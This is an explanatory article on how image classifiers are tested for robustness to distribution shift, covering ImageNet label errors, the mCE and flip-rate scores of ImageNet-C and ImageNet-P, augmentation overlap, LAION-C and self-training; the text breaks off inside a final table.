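# Robustness of image classifiers to distribution shift: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and self-training with unlabelled data

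## Image classifiers, the standard test and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "barbershop". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic steps using millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on example pictures. For more than a decade, researchers have compared classifiers on a single collection of photographs, ImageNet. A classifier can do well on ImageNet and still fail on pictures that differ from its training examples. Three other test sets measure such failures. ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded images, ImageNet-P contains series of nearly identical images, and ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that an earlier model misclassified.

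### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect checked photographs for most English nouns. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Robustness research uses a subset selected by the organisers of a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset in detail. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

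The organisers found candidate pictures by searching for the name of each class, in English and in translation, on several image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers kept it only if a convincing majority said yes. Each picture has one label, even if it shows several objects.

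The organisers never released the labels of the current test images. Researchers therefore use the validation images as their test set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does, with 50,000 training images held back for tuning. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's highest-ranked label matches the label on record. Top-1 error is the share for which it does not. The competition itself used the more lenient top-5 rule, which let a classifier name five classes and required only one to match, because a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and the classifier cannot determine which of the two the label refers to. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes top-1 accuracy as still the most widely reported number in visual recognition. Top-1 accuracy on unaltered validation images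 is called clean accuracy.

Some of the labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, or 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the same new annotations but set aside the images on which the annotators were unsure, and counted 11.1% wrong. Look-alike classes probably explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 12%. A worker asked whether a photograph shows a Saharan horned viper may well accept a sidewinder, a similar snake. Volkov and colleagues corrected this mistake in one image after tracing it to a biologist in Utah.

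Relabelling the validation images changes some classifiers' scores more than others. EVA-02, the strongest network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that does not depend on ImageNet's training labels in the same way, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Some of that rise comes from the new scoring rule, which accepts any of several valid labels. With so many doubtful labels, a lead of a few tenths of a point on the validation set is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another. ImageNet-C has the same errors because it reuses the validation images and their labels. ImageNet-P also reuses the images, but its score compares a classifier's predictions only with each other, so wrong labels don't affect it.

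### From logits to probabilities

The last step of an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ are the logits, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)).

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the predicted class is also the one with the largest logit.

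Training also uses these probabilities. For each training picture, it computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the correct class is the one with logit 4 and 3.17 if it is the one with logit 1.

Predictions made with a confidence of 0.84 are not necessarily right 84% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy on a set of small images with 100 classes. They suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Overconfidence matters for self-training because many variants use confidence to decide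 which machine-made labels to keep.

### The recurring classifiers

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so can detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. It is now mainly a baseline, since the scores for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's.

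ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network from a family introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Shortcut connections carry the input of a group of layers past the group and add it to the output, so the layers need to learn only a correction to the input. This made much deeper networks trainable. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured a clean accuracy of 56.5% for AlexNet and 76.1% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 models were also used to select the photographs in ImageNet-A.

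EfficientNet-L2 is a convolutional network with 480 million parameters, far more than ResNet-50's 26 million. Xie, Luong and colleagues built it for *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) by widening and deepening an existing design. It reached 85.5% accuracy when trained only on ImageNet's labelled images.

Vision transformers are a family of networks that cut a picture into square patches and compute, for each patch, how much information to draw from each of the others. EVA-02 belongs to this family.

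### Three ways for pictures to differ

ImageNet's validation images came from the same kind of search, and passed the same kind of vote, as its training images. Clean accuracy therefore measures how well a classifier classifies new images that resemble its training images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) add in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that these images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and that a classifier may get them right for poor reasons. For instance, cows often stand in green pastures, so a network can score well by treating a green background as a sign of "cow", but it may then misclassify a cow on a beach.

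Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is given in a test or in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test images are unmodified. Added noise and artificial fog are synthetic shifts, while a new set of photographs from other websites, or of household objects in unusual places, is a natural one.

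Edited images are practical for testing because the tester already knows their labels, can set the strength of the edit, and can compare the classifier's output before and after. Unedited photographs need new labels, and they differ from the training set in scene, lighting, object type and much else at once, in ways nobody can express as a formula. But they are closer to the images a classifier receives in use, which is why Taori and colleagues argue that success on edited images cannot be the final goal.

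Adversarial perturbations need separate treatment, although Taori and colleagues count them as synthetic shifts. An attacker computes a small change to the pixels to make one particular classifier fail. A basic attack works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would raise the classifier's loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises it. The resulting picture can look unchanged to a person.

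Hendrycks and Dietterich put these ideas into formulas. Let f be a classifier, and let (x, y) be an image and its correct label, drawn at random from the distribution D that also supplied the training images. Clean accuracy is the probability P(f(x) = y). Now let C be a set of corruptions, such as blur or snow, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over corrupted images:

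E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ).

E stands for the average, or expected value. For small everyday changes, such as shifting the picture by one pixel, Hendrycks and Dietterich use a set ℰ of perturbations ε and define perturbation robustness as average consistency:

E over ε in ℰ of P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ).

This formula does not use the correct label y, so consistency is of little use as a measure without accuracy. For example, a program that answers "goldfish" to every picture has perfect perturbation robustness but a clean accuracy of 0.1%.

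Adversarial robustness, finally, is worst-case accuracy within a small ball around the image:

minimum over δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here δ is the change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ₚ measures its size, and b is the largest size the attacker may use. In one of the attacks that Taori and colleagues ran, each pixel value could change by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. Attack programs normally search for a separate δ for every image.

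In practice, average accuracy is much higher than worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog in a picture under nine out of ten corruptions. Its average accuracy on that picture is 90%, but an attacker who can choose the corruption will always choose the one that makes it fail, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. A good score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-P therefore does not guarantee robustness against an attacker, which neither test was meant to guarantee.

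ImageNet-A is a natural shift by the criterion of Taori and colleagues, because nobody altered the pixels of its photographs and the set stays the same whichever classifier is under test. It is unusually selective, however, since it includes only photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. They are called "natural adversarial examples" for that reason, which can cause confusion about the type of shift.

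### Unlabelled images and self-training

An image is labelled when a person has assigned or checked its class, as in ImageNet's training set. It is weakly labelled when it comes with text that often, but not reliably, describes its content. Instagram hashtags are the main example, and by 2019 researchers had trained classifiers on 3.5 billion pictures tagged this way. An image is unlabelled when it has no label or text, or when the training procedure ignores them. For example, Xie and colleagues took about 300 million pictures from JFT, an internal Google collection, and discarded their labels. Unlabelled images are the easiest to gather, but computing the cross-entropy loss requires a label to compare with the prediction.

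Self-training uses a model to label images that have no labels. The idea goes back to work by Scudder in 1965, according to *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022). A first model, the teacher, trains on the labelled images and then predicts a class, called a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled one. A second model, the student, trains on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, and it can then become the teacher for another round. In *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain that this approach relies on the assumption that images of the same class form dense groups with sparse regions between them. If so, unlabelled images can help show where one class ends and the next begins. The danger is that the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and passes them on, so that errors grow from round to round. Amini and colleagues also note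 that a model which accepts pseudo-labels for all the images at once ends up performing like the one before it. Practical methods therefore modify the basic procedure, for instance by keeping only confident predictions or, in Noisy Student Training, by adding noise to the student's inputs and layers during training. Test-time adaptation uses a related idea to update an already trained model on the unlabelled test images.

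### The question for the three tests

ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier correctly labels pictures that a program has degraded with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage. ImageNet-P measures how often the predicted label changes between nearly identical versions of a picture. ImageNet-A measures how often a classifier correctly labels clear, unedited photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong.

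In 2019 Xie and colleagues reported that self-training greatly improved results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, although they had not designed their method for robustness. Higher scores alone do not show that learning from unlabelled images makes a classifier better at these tasks, because a larger network, or one with higher clean accuracy, might have improved just as much without the extra images.

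## Measuring accuracy on corrupted images with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of degraded copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A program applies each of 15 corruptions to every image at five severities, producing 75 versions of each image and 3.75 million images in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended a classifier's average accuracy on these copies to approximate its corruption robustness.

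### The corruptions and the rules

The corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete units; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause. The blur group imitates the effects of an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject (zoom blur). The weather group has snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group has changes in contrast, elastic transformations that stretch or squeeze small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

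Corruption at severity 1 can be almost unnoticeable, while at severity 5 it can destroy most of the picture. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption randomly within a severity, so each foggy image has different fog. The severity levels are not equally difficult across corruptions. AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise.

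Hendrycks and Dietterich made four further corruptions, one per group, so that researchers could tune a method without using the test corruptions. These are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Some later papers average over all 19 corruptions instead of the original 15, which gives a different score. Others leave out a severity level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, omits severity 5 because it alters the pictures too drastically.

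The protocol allows training on ImageNet and any other images except those in ImageNet-C. It discourages training on the 15 corruptions, and anyone who does so should disclose it. It allows cropping, mirroring and distortions other than the 15, such as uniform noise. The rule exists because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test whether classifiers, like people, cope well with kinds of damage they have never seen, such as a new photo filter. A classifier trained on the test corruptions would score well without this ability.

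Smaller variants of ImageNet-C require less computation. One is CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. However, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, warned that results on such small images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

### Corruption error and mCE

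A tester measures the classifier's top-1 error on each of the 75 versions. Let E(s, c) be that error for corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's error on the same images. The corruption error, CE, is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)].

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions:

mCE = [CE(c₁) + … + CE(c₁₅)] / 15.

Both numbers usually appear as percentages, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work.

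The next table gives their figures for ResNet-50, which has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. The last column is for a second score, relative mCE.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
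| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's CE of 80 means its error is 80% of AlexNet's 88.6%, or about 70.9%. The 15 rounded values in the CE column average 76.9, which matches the published mCE of 76.7 apart from rounding.

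ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but gets about 61% of the corrupted images wrong. The 61% comes from multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error and averaging the results, and it agrees with the plain accuracy of 39.0% that Xie and colleagues list for the same network. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives the corruptions different weights. One percentage point of error adds about 1.8 to the CE for brightness but only about 1.1 to the CE for impulse noise, so two classifiers with the same plain accuracy can have different mCEs.

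### Relative mCE and the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet

A classifier can have a low mCE because corruption does it little harm, or because it makes few errors on any image. Relative mCE tries to isolate the harm by subtracting the clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) − 5 × E(clean)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c) − 5 × A(clean)].

For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points. The ratio of ResNet-50's increase to AlexNet's is 1.04, or 104 in the table. The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions.

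Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks published from 2012 to 2016 in this way:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

mCE falls by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while relative mCE rises slightly. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 78.9% on corrupted ones, an increase of 35.4 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of about 37 points. ResNet-50 misclassifies fewer corrupted images because its error on clean images is lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed.

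That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it has fewer points to lose, and it loses most of them on the noise corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, instead divide a network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. On that measure, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, a clear improvement.

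Other networks in the 2019 experiments also did better on relative mCE. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with a clean error of 22.9%, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. DenseNet-121 had an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8. Its clean error of 25.6% was higher than ResNet-50's, so its lower mCE cannot be a result of higher clean accuracy.

Relative mCE is also misleading unless it is reported with the clean error. A classifier that always answers "goldfish" has a relative mCE of zero, because its error rate is the same on clean and corrupted images.

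### Choices that change the score

ImageNet-C comes in a standard edition with images of 224 by 224 pixels and a larger one of 299 by 299, which is easier for some networks. Xie and colleagues tested EfficientNet-L2 on both. Without self-training, its mCE was 47.5 at 224 pixels and 42.5 at 299. With Noisy Student Training, it was 30.0 and 28.3. The apparent benefit of self-training was therefore 17.5 points at 224 pixels and 14.2 at 299. The earlier best mCE of 45.7 was measured at 224 pixels, so the comparable figure is 30.0, although their headline comparison uses 28.3.

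File compression also affects scores. The released images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. Many testers save disk space by running the corruption code themselves and passing the result straight to the classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found the released files significantly harder to classify than images with the same corruptions applied in memory. Taori and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate tests. Scores from corruptions applied in memory should not go in the same table as scores from the released files.

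Some papers report mCE, while others report plain error or accuracy, sometimes over fewer classes. To compare two published scores, a reader has to check that both use the same edition, files, list of corruptions and formula.

### Training images that resemble the corruptions

Data augmentation changes training images at random, for instance by rotating them or shifting their colours, so that a network learns to ignore such changes. Under the ImageNet-C protocol, researchers are asked to leave the 15 test corruptions out of training, but other augmentations can produce similar images. For example, several slightly shifted copies of a photograph laid over each other look much like motion blur, which is one of the 15.

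Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much the resemblance between training augmentations and test corruptions matters. They formed all 512 possible subsets of nine simple image edits, five geometric and four of colour. They trained networks with these subsets as augmentations and compared the networks' performance on CIFAR-10-C.

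To measure resemblance, they passed images through a separate network before and after an edit t and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer, f(t). The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

d = minimum over a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖,

where a runs over 100,000 edits sampled from the scheme and the average covers random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest edit because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur as augmentations, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

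For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that closer augmentations tended to give lower error. The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

The second half of the study used ImageNet instead of small images. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves, and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C̄ (C-bar), as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed.

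The table gives plain error in per cent, and gains are reductions from the ordinary network's error. AutoAugment combines edits that a search program chose to improve accuracy on clean images. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. AugMix blends several edited copies of an image, and DeepAugment passes the image through another network that distorts it.

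| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage while AugMix keeps more than half. The last row is less certain because it comes from a previously published model trained with different settings.

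Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Their errors on the new set ranged from 3.4 points lower than on ImageNet-C to 1.1 points higher, so the new set is not simply harder. However, results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

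The four held-out corruptions do little to prevent this problem, because they resemble the test corruptions. For example, tuning on speckle noise favours methods that work on Gaussian noise. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and testing on another that looks different. The same concern applies to Noisy Student Training, whose student models learn from images distorted by a set of random edits called RandAugment.

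### Web-trained models and LAION-C

Overlap can also come from the training images. ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer networks first train on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, many of which are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer new to such networks. A high score might reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

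They offer three kinds of evidence. They searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, for the names of corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. Modern networks also get similarly high scores on ImageNet-C. Finally, they computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections by the statistics of their features in a network; a larger value means the collections are less similar. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new test.

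That test, LAION-C, uses six distortions too artificial to be common on the web. *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour. *Glitched* shifts random regions sideways and misaligns the colour channels. *Vertical lines* redraws the picture in short bent strokes. *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with up to 1,000 shapes, and *stickers* covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs. *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

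Each distortion has five intensities. The images come from the ImageNet validation set, but the classifier chooses among only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. With 273 images per class, the set has 131,040 images.

The small number of classes made a comparison with people practical. Nineteen students sat in a darkened booth, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They completed 11,400 trials. They practised on other distortions so that those in the test would be new to them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities; guessing would score about 6%.

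| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Across all six distortions, EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, scored highest at 67.5%. EVA-02 scored 66.8%, the average person 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. Li and colleagues see this as a reversal, since people had easily outperformed networks on distorted pictures only a few years earlier.

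The networks do not seem to succeed in the way people do. Li and colleagues measured how consistently networks and people made mistakes on the same images. The values stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The stickers hide more than 90% of the object at the highest intensity, and some networks still name it, probably from traces of the background. This limits the comparison with people, because the test was not meant to measure whether a network can recognise a dog from the lawn around it.

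Another experiment showed that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. After extra training on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions, one vision transformer's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

There is good evidence that web-trained networks have already been exposed to the ImageNet-C corruptions. The evidence that LAION-C is newer to them is weaker than their low scores suggest. Those scores may partly reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, because Li and colleagues set the intensities so that either people or a particular vision transformer would be reduced to guessing at the top level. The two tests rank networks fairly similarly. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that the tests put roughly five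 out of six pairs of networks in the same order.

Despite its familiarity, ImageNet-C is still not easy for every web-trained network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They counted how many initially correct answers each model lost when the image changed. As training sets grew, the losses fell only moderately on ImageNet-C, but much more on paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same objects.

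They also compared four versions of CLIP, trained on 400 million to 2.5 billion pictures. CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions. These versions lost between 5% and 10% of their correct answers at severity 1, and between 30% and 52% at severity 5. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that corruptions are typically absent from standard training sets, which is nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' explanation. Neither group counted how often corruptions occur in the training images. Mild blur and compression may well be common on the web while severity-5 noise is rare, which would fit both sets of results.

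### What a low mCE can show

A low mCE shows that a classifier makes few errors, compared with AlexNet, on 15 common kinds of image corruption. This is useful to anyone whose cameras produce noisy or blurred pictures, whatever the training images contained. A low mCE also shows that the classifier generalises to new kinds of corruption, but only if its training images contained nothing similar. This is roughly true of a network trained only on ImageNet with cropping and mirroring, but not of one trained on billions of web pictures. For a network trained with heavy augmentation, someone has to check whether the augmented images resemble the test corruptions.

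The variety of corruptions makes it hard to lower mCE with a fix for only one kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from each picture before ResNet-50 classified it, and mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the denoising blurred fine details in pictures with other corruptions, which cancelled out the benefit on noisy ones.

However, robustness to one of the 15 corruptions can carry over to others. Laugros and colleagues trained networks with one corruption at a time and checked which other corruptions each network then handled better. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlapped most, and these eight make up more than half of the mCE. A method that helps with them can therefore lower the mCE substantially while helping much less with the other seven. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with adversarially learned noise improved its average CE by 21 points on the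 eight but by only 5 on the rest.

Laugros and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C does not cover two simple changes, a plain border around the picture and a plain square over part of it. DeepAugment, which had the lowest CEs of the four robust methods they tested, did worse than ordinary training on both. Its CE was 60 against 53 with the border and 72 against 63 with the square.

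## Measuring the stability of predictions with ImageNet-P

A classifier can label most degraded pictures correctly and still change its prediction when a picture moves by one pixel. ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released with ImageNet-C, measures how often such changes happen. They argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust. Unstable predictions could also disrupt programs, such as some used for style transfer, that adjust an image in many small steps according to a network's output.

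### Ten perturbations and their sequences

ImageNet-P contains a sequence of frames for each ImageNet validation image and each of ten perturbations. Two perturbations add noise (Gaussian and shot), two add blur (motion and zoom), two imitate weather or daylight (snow and brightness), and four are geometric (translation, rotation, tilt and scaling). Each sequence has more than 30 frames, so Hendrycks and Dietterich used only ten perturbations to limit the size of the test.

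For eight of the ten perturbation types, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the frame before it. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time. The changes add up, but each is so small that the later frames are still clear. The other two types add noise. Their first frame is the clean image, and every later frame is that image with its own faint noise, so the noisy frames have no natural order.

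The training rules are the same as for ImageNet-C, and the four extra perturbations for tuning are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear. Random cropping is still allowed, although it overlaps with the translation perturbation.

### Flip probability and mFR

A flip is a change in the top-ranked label between two frames. Suppose a perturbation p has m sequences of n frames each, and let x(i, j) be frame j of sequence i. The flip probability of a classifier f is the share of neighbouring frames with different labels:

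FP(p) = [number of pairs (i, j), with j from 2 to n, for which f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1))] / [m × (n − 1)].

For the two noise perturbations, the comparison is always with the clean first frame, so x(i, 1) replaces x(i, j − 1).

The two rules can give very different results for the same predictions. Suppose the label changes at frame 11 of a 31-frame sequence and never changes back. Comparing neighbours counts this lasting change only once, giving 1/30. The noise rule counts every frame that differs from the first, which here means frames 11 to 31, giving 21/30. If the label instead alternated between two classes at every frame, comparing neighbours would penalise the flickering heavily, giving 30/30, while the noise rule would give 15/30.

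The flip rate divides the flip probability by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations:

FR(p) = FP(p) / FP of AlexNet(p)

mFR = [FR(p₁) + … + FR(p₁₀)] / 10.

As with mCE, AlexNet scores 100. The table gives Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for AlexNet and three other networks. VGG-19 is a 19-layer convolutional network without shortcut connections.

| Perturbation | AlexNet flip probability (%) | VGG-19 flip rate | ResNet-18 flip rate | ResNet-50 flip rate |
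|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65 | 75 | 74 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 30.06 | 76 | 73 | 58 |
| Motion blur | 9.30 | 82 | 75 | 64 |
| Zoom blur | 5.94 | 84 | 85 | 72 |
| Snow | 11.93 | 73 | 75 | 63 |
| Brightness | 4.89 | 74 | 78 | 62 |
| Translation | 11.01 | 41 | 63 | 44 |
| Rotation | 13.10 | 54 | 66 | 52 |
| Tilt | 7.05 | 60 | 73 | 57 |
| Scaling | 23.53 | 49 | 66 | 48 |

ResNet-50's mFR is 58.0, but its predicted label changes in only about 7.9% of comparisons. As with mCE, dividing by AlexNet's values gives the perturbations different weights. One extra percentage point of flips raises the flip rate by about 20 for brightness but about 3 for shot noise.

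A second score, the top-5 distance, covers applications that show users several suggestions. It compares the five highest-ranked classes in two frames and adds up how many places each class has moved. The distance is 0 if the lists are identical, 2 if the first and second classes swap places, and 12 if the order of all five is reversed. Once a class has left the top five, falling further adds nothing. Dividing by AlexNet's distance and averaging over the perturbations gives the mean top-5 distance, mT5D. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not use the predicted probabilities because some networks are more overconfident than others.

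### Why mFR needs accuracy beside it

A classifier that answers "goldfish" to every picture never flips, so its mFR is zero, the best possible score. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no natural way to define a "relative mFR" that would correct for this, so anyone reporting mFR should also report clean accuracy.

The subject of the picture stays the same throughout a sequence, so if only one label is correct, two different answers cannot both be right. Frequent flips therefore imply frequent errors, but a classifier that never flips can still be wrong in every frame.

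A flip can also correct an error. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a test of models that locate items on a computer screen, found that changes in visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 outcomes. The flips made 378 results worse and 320 better, so the net change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about pictures, counts the two directions separately. On one of its question sets, severe corruptions changed 6.3% of answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. Flips on ImageNet-P can be counted the same way, because the correct label of each original validation image is known.

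### Rankings on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the two tests rank networks differently. Batch normalisation, which appears in the table, rescales the values inside a network to a common range.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
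| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
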